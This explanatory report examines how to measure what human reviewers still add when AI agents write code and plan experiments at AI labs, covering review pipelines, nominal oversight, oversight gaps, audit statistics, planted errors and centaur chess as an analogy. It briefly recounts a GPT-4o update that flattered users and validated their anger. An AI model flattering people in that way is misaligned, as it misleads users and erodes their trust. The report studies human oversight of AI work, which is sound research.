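# Measuring what human reviewers still contribute to AI-assisted research

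## How AI-assisted research is reviewed, and what could go wrong

In AI-assisted research, AI systems do part of the work, such as writing code, running experiments, analysing results or proposing what to try next. Human review is the step at which a person looks at that work and decides whether it may go ahead. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, now use existing models to help build the next ones. They rely on both automated checks and human approval to keep mistakes out.

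Toner, Beers and colleagues observe in *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that AI systems are increasingly integral to research at these companies. Some people expect this to lead to fully automated research, much faster progress and less human control over the outcome. Others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software. Either way, somebody has to decide whether the work is right, and that process is easiest to follow for a single piece of code.

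### One change, from request to experiment

A lab keeps its software in a codebase, a shared body of computer instructions that may run to millions of lines. To change it, people normally edit a separate copy and then open a pull request, a proposed change that shows which lines would be removed and added, with a short description of its purpose. In code review, colleagues read the pull request and can comment on particular lines, ask for changes or reject it. Approval, often given with a single click, records the decision that the change may go in. Merging then adds the change to the shared codebase, where other people's work starts to depend on it.

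AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no step-by-step instruction, now often write the code changes that people wrote until recently. Suppose a researcher suspects that a training dataset is full of near-identical documents and wants to know whether removing them would produce a better model. The researcher describes the goal in a few sentences and need not watch the agent work. The agent finds the code that loads the data, drafts a plan, writes a filter that drops duplicates, tries it on a sample, fixes what breaks and opens a pull request.

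Automated tests run next. A test is a small program that runs the code on an input with a known right answer and compares the output to that answer. For example, given three documents, two of them identical, the filter should return two. Tests cover only the cases their writer thought of. If the same agent wrote both the filter and the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both.

An AI reviewer may then read the change. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer that runs on its model Claude checks proposed changes for bugs, security flaws and other defects before they can merge, according to *When AI builds itself*, the company's 2026 account of its own use of AI. Anthropic estimated that this kind of review, applied to every change, would have caught roughly a third of the bugs that its engineers had missed and that caused past incidents on its public site, claude.ai.

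A person then reviews the change. They see the agent's description, the passing test results, the AI reviewer's comments and the changed lines, of which there may be several hundred. They can read every line, run the filter on tricky documents they choose, or skim the description and click approve. Whichever they do, the record shows only that they approved the change.

After the change is merged, the lab trains two small models, one on the filtered data and one on the original. Suppose the filter compares only the first 500 characters of each document. It then treats thousands of different court rulings as duplicates because they open with the same formal header, and removes all but one. The tests pass because the documents in them differ from the first word onward. The model trained on the filtered data scores worse, so the researcher concludes that removing duplicates does harm, and the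 team drops a good idea. An error like this, which passes every human and automated check and is discovered only later or never, is called an escaped defect. In research, the damage is often a false belief, which doesn't cause a crash or trigger an alert.

Some work gets less human attention than this. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, published a ladder of "Steps of AI Adoption" and placed Anthropic on step three, pushing toward step four. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), the safeguards at step three are automatic reviews and control over what goes into the agents, and people step in only for exceptions. At step four, Claude starts most of the agents, which number in the hundreds or thousands, and people steer by stating what they intend.

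### How a research plan passes through

Code is only one of a lab's products. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and AI can take part in each. For example, a researcher might pose a question. An agent then looks through earlier results, proposes half a dozen experiments, estimates the computing time each would need, and ranks them. The researcher picks one, edits it or rejects them all. Agents run the chosen experiment and return the results with an interpretation and a suggested next step, which the researcher can again accept or refuse.

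Research plans get weaker checks than code does. Nobody can test a plan against a known right answer before the work starts, so more depends on the judgement of whoever approves it.

That person may also approve the work only once. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment, tested their ideas and shared findings with one another, over 800 cumulative hours of work. Anthropic describes direction-setting as the only meaningful role a human played. Whether that counts as human review is partly a matter of taste, since people made their decisions before there was anything to check.

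### The share of code that AI writes

All three companies report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, as Bodkin and colleagues note. However, the companies did not all count the same thing.

As of May 2026, Anthropic can attribute to Claude more than 80% of the lines of code merged to production, meaning the code that runs the company's systems. That share was in the low single digits before it released Claude Code in February 2025. The company considers the current figure conservative because its attribution has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more if scripts and experimental code are included. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a figure of 80% for his company in an interview. Google (2026) stated in April that 75% of its new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous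 autumn. The figure was 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026).

The same shift is visible outside the labs. On GitHub, where much of the world's software is stored and reviewed, agents opened more than 40% of all pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026).

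None of these percentages measures how closely anyone reads the code. We know from Google's phrase that engineers approved the code, but not what approving it involved. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly finds that some components of AI research are getting automated "but humans remain involved", which could mean that someone spends an afternoon with the code or just clicks to approve it.

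Volume matters at least as much as share. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality, but quantity is the problem for a reviewer. An engineer who spent one hour a day reviewing in 2024 would need eight hours to give each line the same attention at eight times the volume. People who no longer type code have more time to read it, which can make up some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

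Anthropic acknowledges that human code review has become a new bottleneck. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, describes the same shift from writing code to reviewing it, which her team recognized through one enormous pull request. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, see a review bottleneck in data from 718 firms that adopted coding agents. A lab with this kind of bottleneck can let work queue, hire more reviewers, hand more of the checking to AI, or review less carefully, which is the only option that requires no decision by anyone.

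### What a reviewer can add, and how it can stop

A reviewer can make a difference by catching an error. In the example, a reviewer asks what happens to documents that share a header, notices the 500-character cut-off and sends the change back, so the experiment's result is sound.

A reviewer can also matter by redirection, a human decision that changes which plan, experiment or approach the lab pursues. Suppose the filter is flawless, but the reviewer looks at the pull request and points out a bigger problem than duplicates, which is that the dataset contains the questions on which the lab later tests its models. The team shelves the filter and investigates that problem instead. Testing the filter or reading its code line by line would not have led them there. Redirection is also harder to see afterwards than a caught error, because it results in an experiment that nobody ran rather than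 a corrected line of code.

Reviewers may keep approving changes after they have stopped reading them closely or understanding them. This can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest. A reviewer who has approved fifty sound changes in a row will tend to read the next one faster. A reviewer who has not written code for months knows the codebase less well, and so is less able to judge something that looks slightly off. One Anthropic employee, in remarks that the company published, described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bodkin and colleagues collect similar remarks from OpenAI. The researcher Daniel Selsam wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and a colleague who posts under the name roon recalled that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago. People who post about such things may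 not be typical, but these individual impressions do come from inside the two companies.

In the end state, called nominal oversight, review still formally takes place but no longer changes outcomes, because the reviewers would not notice or correct what is wrong. Pull requests still need and get approval, so a count of approvals looks the same as it did when reviewers were finding problems.

This problem affects rules as well as code quality. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, issued a consensus statement that would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves unless people explicitly approve the step and help with it. A lab could meet the approval requirement with a click. Bodkin and colleagues argue that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless", and that the volume of output threatens to overwhelm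 human oversight long before AI produces work that experts couldn't understand even with enough time. An approver who doesn't understand the work can still be held responsible for it or halt everything in an emergency, but neither would have saved the experiment on duplicates.

### Capacity, achievement and demand

"Human oversight" is a loose phrase, and a lab can have plenty of it in one sense and almost none in another. Chan and colleagues supply a more exact vocabulary. On their definition, someone has oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it in order to get the outputs they want, for instance by reviewing AI output for errors. They then distinguish the following:

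- **Oversight capacity** is the ability to oversee. It includes the expertise to understand the work and the resources for controlling it, such as staff time and monitoring tools.
- **Oversight achieved** is how much oversight actually takes place.
- **Oversight demand** is how much oversight the work needs.
- **The oversight gap** is demand minus the oversight achieved.

The subtraction leaves out capacity because a lab can have it and not use it, whether to save money or through negligence. A researcher who knows the dataset well and could have found the 500-character cut-off in half an hour has the capacity, but if they spend only two minutes on the agent's description, they achieve very little oversight. Demand depends on how often the agent makes such mistakes and how much depends on the result.

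None of this has a natural unit. Chan and colleagues look at changes in demand rather than fixing an absolute level, because people differ over how much speed or money they would give up for safety.

Automation can narrow or widen the gap between the oversight research needs and the oversight it gets. Agents may come to make fewer errors than people, they leave extensive logs that reviewers can inspect, and labs can monitor them continuously in a way human staff would not accept. AI can also do some of the checking. But agents produce more experiments and code per day to review, their errors may be harder to notice, and researchers who no longer do hands-on work can lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors. A lab with good agents may employ fewer researchers, leaving fewer people to review the work. Automating routine work frees researchers' time for oversight, but they may spend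 it on making models more capable, and faster progress makes each decision more consequential, which increases the need for oversight.

Nominal oversight and a large oversight gap usually occur together, but not always. An empty approval would do little harm if the agent's work contained almost no errors and little depended on it. It could do great harm if an agent that makes subtle mistakes had written the code that trains a lab's next model. The approval records would look the same in both cases.

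### The question

To find out whether its human reviewers still change outcomes, either by catching errors or by redirecting work, a lab needs to know their marginal contribution, the difference between the outcome with human review and the outcome the same pipeline would have reached without it. A decline in that contribution could mean that oversight has become a formality, but it could also have a harmless cause. A reviewer who changes nothing may have lost the ability to see what is wrong, or the work may have nothing wrong in it. A useful measurement has to distinguish these two cases while there is still time to act.

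## What it means for a reviewer to make a difference

A reviewer's marginal contribution is the difference between the outcome with human review and the outcome without it. For any single change, only one of these outcomes happens. When a reviewer sends back a faulty duplicate filter, nobody trains a model on the badly filtered data, so nobody learns how much harm the filter would have done or whether a colleague would have spotted the mistake the next morning.

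Courts have the same problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner et al., 2024) studies bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases an arrested person without a deposit or demands cash bail. In a randomly chosen subset of hearings, the judge also received a recommendation from a risk-scoring algorithm. If the judge demands cash, nobody can observe how that person would have behaved if released without it. Because the recommendations were assigned at random, the researchers could still estimate the difference in error rates between hearings with and without a recommendation, though not either rate by itself.

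The algorithm never decided a case alone, so researchers could only calculate limits on the difference between its performance and the judge's. Those limits were tight enough to show that the algorithm alone would have made more mistakes than the judge about who would miss a court date or commit a new violent crime, so the judge added something. The judge's decisions differed from the algorithm's recommendations in slightly more than 30% of cases, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the disagreements made the decisions better or worse.

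A lab could likewise compare people working with AI against AI working alone. Chan and colleagues recommend such trials for AI research tasks, but caution that interpreting the results depends on how the people and the AI divide the work. If the person mostly oversees the AI and the pair does better than the AI alone, oversight is still improving the output. The same result doesn't show whether oversight helps if the two work on separate parts of the task.

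### Writing it out

For errors, the contribution breaks down into terms that a lab can try to measure one at a time:

marginal contribution = (errors reaching the reviewer × catch rate × chance that a catch leads to a fix × harm avoided per fix) − cost of delay and false alarms

The errors that reach the reviewer are those the agent made and the automated checks missed. The catch rate is the share of these errors that the reviewer finds. Because the terms in the bracket multiply, the benefit is zero if any one of them is zero.

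A reviewer can notice a real problem without changing the outcome. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They hadn't named the problem as flattery. The company's automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good, so it launched the update anyway, and began rolling it back three days later.

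A reviewer who catches an error prevents only the harm it would otherwise have caused. If the error would have crashed the experiment in its first minute, catching it in review saves about a minute. Catching a bug in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code would have made a much larger difference. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic shipped a change that was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change had passed multiple human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10, so a reviewer who caught it before release would have spared users 15 days of a worse product.

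Review also takes time, both for the reviewer and for everyone waiting. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) reports that AI-generated changes drew 1.92 times as many review threads that had to be settled before merging, but engineers were less likely to undo those changes afterward. The extra review may have removed the errors. But AI-generated code also failed automated builds more often, so automated checks may have caught many of the errors instead.

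False alarms also count against a reviewer's contribution, because a reviewer can often raise the catch rate just by objecting more. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets in images. Only mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms.

### Catches that somebody else would have made

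Human reviewers' marginal contribution consists of the errors that would have got through without them. It is easier to count all the errors they find, but that measures their average contribution, which includes errors that a test or an AI reviewer would have caught anyway.

A reviewer's average and marginal contributions can differ widely. Suppose a batch of work contains 50 errors, and automated checks catch all but the 10 hardest. A person who reads the same work independently finds 15 errors, so the average contribution is 15 whichever errors those are. The marginal contribution counts only the errors that the checks missed. If the checks caught all 15, it is zero. If the person is equally good at finding hard and easy errors, 3 of the 15 will be hard ones, and the marginal contribution is 3. If the person finds all 10 hard errors and 5 others, it is 10.

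Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked out the general rule for radiologists who look for breast cancer on X-rays with the help of software. If the person and the machine examine each case separately, then

chance that both miss = (machine's miss rate × person's miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures whether the machine and the person tend to miss the same errors. In the example, the machine misses 20% of errors and the person misses 70%, so if their misses were unrelated, 14% of errors, or 7 of the 50, would get past both. If the person catches only errors the machine also catches, 10 of the 50, or 20%, get past both, and the covariance is +6 percentage points. If the person catches every error the machine misses, none get past both, and the covariance is −14 points. A lab therefore needs the covariance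 as well as the two miss rates to know what its reviewers add.

The formula should therefore use the reviewer's catch rate on errors that the checks missed, which may be much lower than the reviewer's general rate. Strigini and colleagues give an example, with invented but realistic numbers, in which the radiologist sees the software's marks while reading. Their figures imply that the radiologist finds 81% of all cancers but only 54% of those that the software failed to mark, because the cases that are hard for the software are also hard for the radiologist.

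Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, come close to measuring the margin in real work. They studied changes to instruction files, which are plain-text files that tell coding agents how to behave in a particular codebase. In 139 pull requests, an AI reviewer and a person both reviewed an instruction file written by AI. In 109 of them (78%), the person raised a substantive concern that the AI reviewer missed, such as a rule that was out of date or shouldn't exist.

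That is a large margin, but it comes from a kind of file that suits human reviewers. No test can check whether a sentence of instructions is wise, and Yang and colleagues cite much better results for AI reviewers on ordinary code. The margin also covers only the pull requests that both people and AI reviewed. Of all 2,870 pull requests in the study, 72% received no substantive review of the instruction file from anyone, so people didn't contribute whatever they could have to those files.

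*From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) finds that human and AI reviewers of ordinary code focus on different things. Security made up 19.1% of human reviews and 2.0% of a sample of 2,000 AI reviews. Engineers acted on AI reviews about security or correctness about as often as on human ones. The difference in focus suggests that people still add something on security, although what reviewers comment on is only a rough guide to what they would catch.

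A person's marginal contribution also changes when the AI reviewer changes. After the Claude Code bug, Anthropic ran its AI reviewer again on the code changes that had caused it, this time with access to the related code. The reviewer found the bug when running on Opus 4.7 but not on the older Opus 4.6. A person who had caught that bug would have made a marginal contribution over the reviewer running on Opus 4.6, but the same work would have made none over the reviewer running on Opus 4.7 with the same access.

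### A thousand changes

Suppose a lab merges 1,000 changes a month. At first, 50 of them carry a serious error. Automated checks catch 80% of those, which leaves 10. The human reviewer catches 30% of the remaining errors and removes 3, assuming every catch leads to a fix.

A year later the agents are better, and only 10 changes in 1,000 carry a serious error. The automated checks have also improved and catch 90% of these errors, so one remains. The same reviewer still catches 30% of the errors that remain, which now comes to 0.3 per 1,000 changes, or about one every three months.

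But suppose the AI has not improved. Ten errors still reach the reviewer, who is tired or out of practice and now catches 3% of them, so this reviewer also removes 0.3 errors on average.

| Per 1,000 changes | At first | Better AI | Lapsed review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes with a serious error | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Share caught by automated checks | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Errors reaching the reviewer | 10 | 1 | 10 |
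| Reviewer's catch rate | 30% | 30% | 3% |
| Errors the reviewer removes | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Errors that escape | 7 | 0.7 | 9.7 |

The number of errors reviewers catch falls by 90% in both cases, so we can't use it to distinguish better AI from absent review. We could use the share of errors they catch or the number they miss, but a lab's ordinary records include neither.

Suppose each serious error wastes 20 hours of work and a careful review takes three minutes per change, or 50 hours per 1,000 changes. At first the reviewer saves 60 hours and spends 50, a gain of 10. With better AI the reviewer saves only 6 hours and still spends 50, a loss of 44. The lapsed reviewer also saves 6 hours but spends 20 seconds per change, or just under 6 hours in total, for a slight gain. A manager who looked only at net hours would therefore prefer the lapsed reviewer to the careful one with better AI, even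 though escaped errors waste 194 hours under lapsed review and 14 with better AI.

The example also assumes that the reviewer's behavior stays the same as errors become rarer, but it may change. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the classic experiment, in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, attribute this pattern mainly to people wanting more evidence before they report a target, rather than becoming less able to see it.

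Reading code differs from searching an image, so the numbers won't carry over. But if the tendency does, better AI would itself lower the catch rate. The reviewer in the second case might catch 10% of errors instead of 30%, and so remove 0.1 errors. A lab could then correctly conclude that the AI had improved and easily overlook that the review had weakened.

### How little a clean record proves

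A lab could try to count escaped errors by having an auditor re-examine some of the changes that reviewers approved. If a fraction f of those changes carry an error, one check comes back clean with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all come back clean with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose the auditor checks 100 changes and never misses an error. Under lapsed review, about 9.7 changes in 1,000 contain an error, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9903¹⁰⁰, or 62%. More than a third of such audits would find nothing, even though the reviewer has almost stopped catching errors. The auditor would have to check about 310 changes to have a 95% chance of finding an error.

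The same formula gives an upper limit on the true failure rate when n checks find no failures. Setting (1 − f)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for f gives approximately 3/n if n is more than about 30, so the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from zero to about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to reports of keyhole surgery in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 0.4%, or even 12%, depending on the size of the series. For the lab, 100 audits that find no errors are compatible with an error in 3% of changes, about three times the rate under lapsed review. To show that the error rate is no higher than 0.07%, the rate in the case with better AI, the auditor would need about 4,300 audits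 without an error, which is more than four months of the lab's entire output.

These figures assume that the checks are independent. If one agent repeats the same misunderstanding in 40 changes, checking all 40 may reveal little more than checking one. The upper limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate. A team with 30 clean audits has an upper limit of 10% and a team with 300 has one of 1%, even if their work is equally good. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits to be cautious can backfire when they feed into later decisions. Here, the lab could end up sending its best reviewers to the team with the fewest audits rather than the one with the most errors.

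A month without catches also does little to show whether the AI has improved or review has lapsed. With 1,000 changes in the month, the chance of no catches is 70% with better AI and 74% with lapsed review. Planted errors, which the lab knows about and puts in front of reviewers on purpose, are far more informative. A reviewer who catches 30% of errors would miss all of ten planted errors only 3% of the time, while one who catches 3% would miss them all 74% of the time.

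### What the formula leaves out

People may work more carefully because they know someone will look. Engineers in *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) described accountability to colleagues as something like a social contract, whereas with an AI reviewer they answered only to their own standards. If an engineer checks an agent's work because a colleague will review it, fewer errors reach the reviewer, but the formula doesn't count that reduction as anyone's contribution.

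Suppose the lab would have had 60 errors instead of 50 if no one had expected human review. The automated checks would have let 12 through, compared with the 7 that escape when a person reviews. Review's true contribution is then 5 errors, although the reviewer caught only 3. Expecting review could instead lead to more errors, if people get careless because they count on the reviewer to find their mistakes. A lab that withheld review from some changes without telling anyone would miss either effect, because everyone would still expect a reviewer to look.

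Review can also be worthwhile as insurance against rare but very harmful errors. In the case with better AI, careful review lost 44 hours per 1,000 changes because each error wasted only 20 hours. But suppose one in every 200 errors reaching the reviewer would waste 50,000 hours, for example by ruining a long training run. The average harm per error rises to about 270 hours. For every 1,000 changes, a reviewer who removes 0.3 errors now saves 81 hours and spends 50. Such an error would reach the reviewer about once in 200,000 changes, so the lab could go for years without seeing one and conclude that review was a waste. The calculation favors review by assuming that the reviewer catches these rare errors as often as the others.

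It makes sense, then, to focus human review where an error would do the most harm. The Claude Code team appears to do this. According to an interview published by Willison, people still review critical changes, while the team increasingly relies on automated review for the "outer layers" of the product.

Reviewers also learn from what they read. Someone who has reviewed 40 correct changes to the code that loads the training data has caught no defects, but may be the only person who can work out what went wrong when that code breaks. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of code review research, treats this transfer of knowledge as no less critical than finding defects. The benefit appears later, when people catch more defects or repair them faster, often in somebody else's work.

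Redirection needs a separate calculation because there may be no error to catch. Its value is the gap between the plan that the lab pursued and the plan that it would otherwise have pursued:

value of redirection = value of the chosen plan − value of the plan that would have gone ahead

In the earlier example, a reviewer stopped work on removing duplicates because the dataset contained the questions the lab uses to test its models. Suppose fixing this problem was worth 30 days of research time and removing duplicates would have been worth 5. The reviewer then contributed the difference, 25 days. If a colleague would have noticed the problem two weeks later, the contribution is smaller, because the lab would have got most of the benefit anyway. If the agent had already ranked investigating the test questions first and would have gone ahead with it, a person who approved that choice after a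 week of hard thought contributed nothing by this measure.

The gap can also be negative. A senior researcher who replaces the agent's plan with a worse one redirects the work as much as one who replaces it with a better one, and both count the same in a tally of changed plans. To tell them apart, the lab has to estimate how well the abandoned plan would have worked, usually without having tried it.

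## The record of human and computer teams in chess

In chess, unlike in a lab, people can get close to observing the outcome both with and without human help. A chess program, or engine, can play a tournament alone or with a person who has the final say over its moves, and every game ends in a score. A person and an engine that choose moves together are called a centaur. In freestyle chess, entrants may use any help they like or let an engine play alone.

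In 1994, before any computer had beaten a world chess champion, the computer scientist Fred Brooks expected that one eventually would. He bet that the champion would then beat that computer if given a good chess tool of his own, as Mind Matters' *Can Big Data Beat the Humans Who Compile It?* (2018) recounts. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

### From León to the last freestyle events

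In June 1998 Kasparov played Veselin Topalov at León in Spain, each with a computer. According to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, each player had an hour per game and could consult a database of past games in two of the six games and an engine in the other four. The match ended 3–3. Kasparov won a five-minute playoff without computers, which Polhill (1998), in *Chess*, a column in the *Independent*, called the only decent chess of the event. Because both sides had a computer, the match couldn't show whether a human and computer team was stronger than an engine alone.

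Chess engines and centaurs (teams of humans and computers) regularly competed in the PAL/CSS tournaments. Eight took place online between May 2005 and April 2008, with $132,000 in prizes, according to a timeline by Ozymandias (2019), the online name of the freestyle player Juan Molina. When four teams were left in the first event, ChessBase tentatively concluded in *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) that the strongest chess player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer. Four days later, it reported in *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) that two American amateurs with three computers had won the event after beating teams of strong grandmasters.

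The amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, had ratings of 1685 and 1398, which are ordinary for club players, while grandmasters usually have 2500 or more. Two versions of Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine with up to 32 processors, failed to reach the quarter-finals. The result suggests that skill in running engines could matter more than skill at chess, although one knockout tournament involves few games.

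Engines playing alone sometimes did well in these events. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reported that Mission Control, a 32-processor machine with no human partner, came first among 112 entrants in the qualifier for the sixth tournament. It came sixth in the final, and a team led by Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, won (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). Centaurs generally did better in finals like this one, where everybody played everybody and people could prepare for particular opponents.

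The most useful figures come from the Freestyle Battle of 2014, in which 30 entrants each played all the others, with 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move. Before each round, entrants could choose whether to play as a centaur (a human and computer team) or let an engine play alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014), written by the tournament director, reports 96 games between centaurs and engines in the first 18 of the 29 rounds. The centaurs won 24, drew 59 and lost 13, for a score of 53.5 to 42.5.

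The centaurs scored 56%, but they had White, who moves first, in 54 of the games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, so an even split of colours would have given them about 54%. With so few games, the 95% confidence interval around that figure runs from roughly 49% to 60%, so the lead could be luck. Twenty of the 24 wins came with White, and Nickel concluded from this that the centaurs' advantage lay mainly in exploiting the opening. Against one private engine on very fast hardware, they only broke even over 30 games.

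Intagrand, a centaur (a team of humans and computers), won the Freestyle Battle 2014 with 20.5 points out of 29, a point more than anybody else (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). Intagrand had four human members, one of them a specialist in opening databases (Ang, *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*, 2014). The runner-up, Alvin Alcala, competed by himself.

Three years later the engine Zor won a similar event, the Ultimate Challenge, but its margin was too small to support the conclusion of a commentator, quoted in Mind Matters, that computers were now superior to teams of people and computers. Zor had 11.5 points from 20 games and several centaurs had 11, according to a table that Ozymandias compiled late in the event in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. The table puts Zor's performance 11 rating points above the best regular centaur's, a difference that predicts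 Zor would score less than 52% in a match between them. Zor had also faced two much weaker opponents, one of whom repeated another player's losing moves as far as move 26.

Correspondence chess should give people the most room to contribute, because they have days for each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines. In its 33rd world championship final, which ran from November 2022 to August 2025, 126 of the 136 games were draws. Tani (2025) told the federation's congress in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that the other ten counted as wins only because one player, the former champion A. S. Dronov, died during the event. Ten people now share the title. The federation couldn't find 17 qualified players willing to enter the next final, so it started with 15, and Tani proposed postponing the one after that from late 2026 to 2027.

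### What the person did

*What are humans still good for?* (2013), a post by the economist Tyler Cowen on the blog Marginal Revolution, lists four ways a person could improve on a chess engine. The person could steer the engine away from lines not worth searching, notice where two engines disagreed and make both search deeper, manage the clock, and set traps for an opponent whose prepared opening moves were known. Nickel adds that a person could use general chess knowledge to choose between moves that the engines rate as equal.

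A game from the 2014 event shows how much could depend on comparing engines. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, had a winning queen check available, but several engines rated it as a draw because it relied on a rook sacrifice that pays off about ten moves later. In tests afterwards, Houdini needed 80 minutes on a four-core computer to rank the check first, and Stockfish needed three minutes. Günes thought for three and a half minutes, trusted the engines and exchanged pieces into an equal ending. Meanwhile, his opponent was running the engine Komodo and saw it analysing the winning move. Günes could have won by consulting a different engine.

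People lost these jobs at different times. As engines improved, they needed less help with the clock and with pruning their search, but people remained useful in opening preparation for longer. In the forum thread *$20,000 ICUC*, Thomas Zipproth, who built the computer-generated opening book Cerebellum, described a change he had first noticed about a year and a half before the 2017 tournament. Before then, he could not solve some positions by calculation. Now he could solve practically any opening problem, except for a few blocked positions and endgames, by computing more lines and adding games that the book had lost.

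Players had to know the programs' strengths and weaknesses to choose between them. Cowen recalls that players knew that one engine was good in endgames and another was poor with blocked pawns. As engines approached perfect play, they recommended different moves less often, and it became harder to say which to trust. Researchers have since automated the choice. In *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers*, Cowen describes a system that combines up to ten versions of the chess program AlphaZero, each trained for a different strategy. The system switches to another version when one gets stuck, and it plays better than AlphaZero alone.

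People still direct engines when they prepare for human opponents. The grandmaster Speelman (2025) writes in *Hand versus chip* that top players search well down the engine's list for a decent move that their opponent may not have studied. Such a move works because the opponent has to answer it without a computer. Against another engine, it would usually be a small concession.

Having a person on the team also had disadvantages. An engine playing alone loses no time to typing, calculates during the opponent's thinking time, and doesn't click on the wrong square. Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, lists five games in the Freestyle Battle in which a blunder clearly changed the result. A mouse slip or a mistyped move caused three of the blunders, and an engine bug caused one.

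### Regan's study of the moves

Tournament scores combine the person's contribution with hardware, opening books and luck. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, examined the moves themselves. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he compared 850 performances from the PAL/CSS tournaments with 849 performances by engines alone from 2005 to 2008. A performance is a set of at least 100 moves by one entrant. Half of the engine performances came from international computer tournaments and half from long matches run by a testing group called CEGT.

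Stockfish 4, an engine released in August 2013, judged every move. Regan had used Rybka 3 in an earlier version of the study, but many of the freestyle teams had played with older versions of Rybka, which could have biased the results. He reports three measures:

- Move agreement is the percentage of moves that match Stockfish's first choice.
- Average error is the value of Stockfish's choice minus the value of the move played, in pawns, averaged over all moves.
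- Scaled error is the same average with less weight on errors in lopsided positions, where both people and engines tend to make larger ones.

The two groups were almost equal in size, so equally good play should have given each about half of the top 100 places. Ranked by move agreement, the freestyle group took 85 of them, including 8 of the top 10. Ranked by either measure of error, it took slightly fewer than half. Regan attributes this to the CEGT games, whose engines made smaller errors than those in the other computer tournaments. The CEGT engines also had more time, with two hours for the first 40 moves, while freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes plus a few seconds per move for the whole game.

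Agreement and average error can rank players differently because agreement measures only how often a player departs from Stockfish's choice, while error also measures how much each departure loses. Suppose one player departs on 35 moves in 100 and loses 0.2 pawns each time, for an average error of 0.07 pawns per move. Another departs on 42 moves in 100 but loses only 0.1 pawns each time, for an average of 0.042. The first player agrees with Stockfish more often but plays worse by Stockfish's evaluation.

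Agreement with the engine also depends on the position. If the opponent has just taken your queen and you can take theirs back, there is usually only one sensible move, which any strong player will find. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, used a statistical model to project how often a player of fixed strength would play the engine's top choice in different sets of positions. For a player rated 3050, the projection was 65.0% in positions from three freestyle finals and 59.5% in positions from engine games of the same period. The gap shrank to 3.5 points when they left out everything after move 60.

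So the people in centaurs had been steering games towards earlier crises, and that alone would raise their agreement with Stockfish, even if they chose no better moves within each position. This was redirection, in the terms used for research, because the games took a different course. But the agreement figure doesn't measure whether the new course was better.

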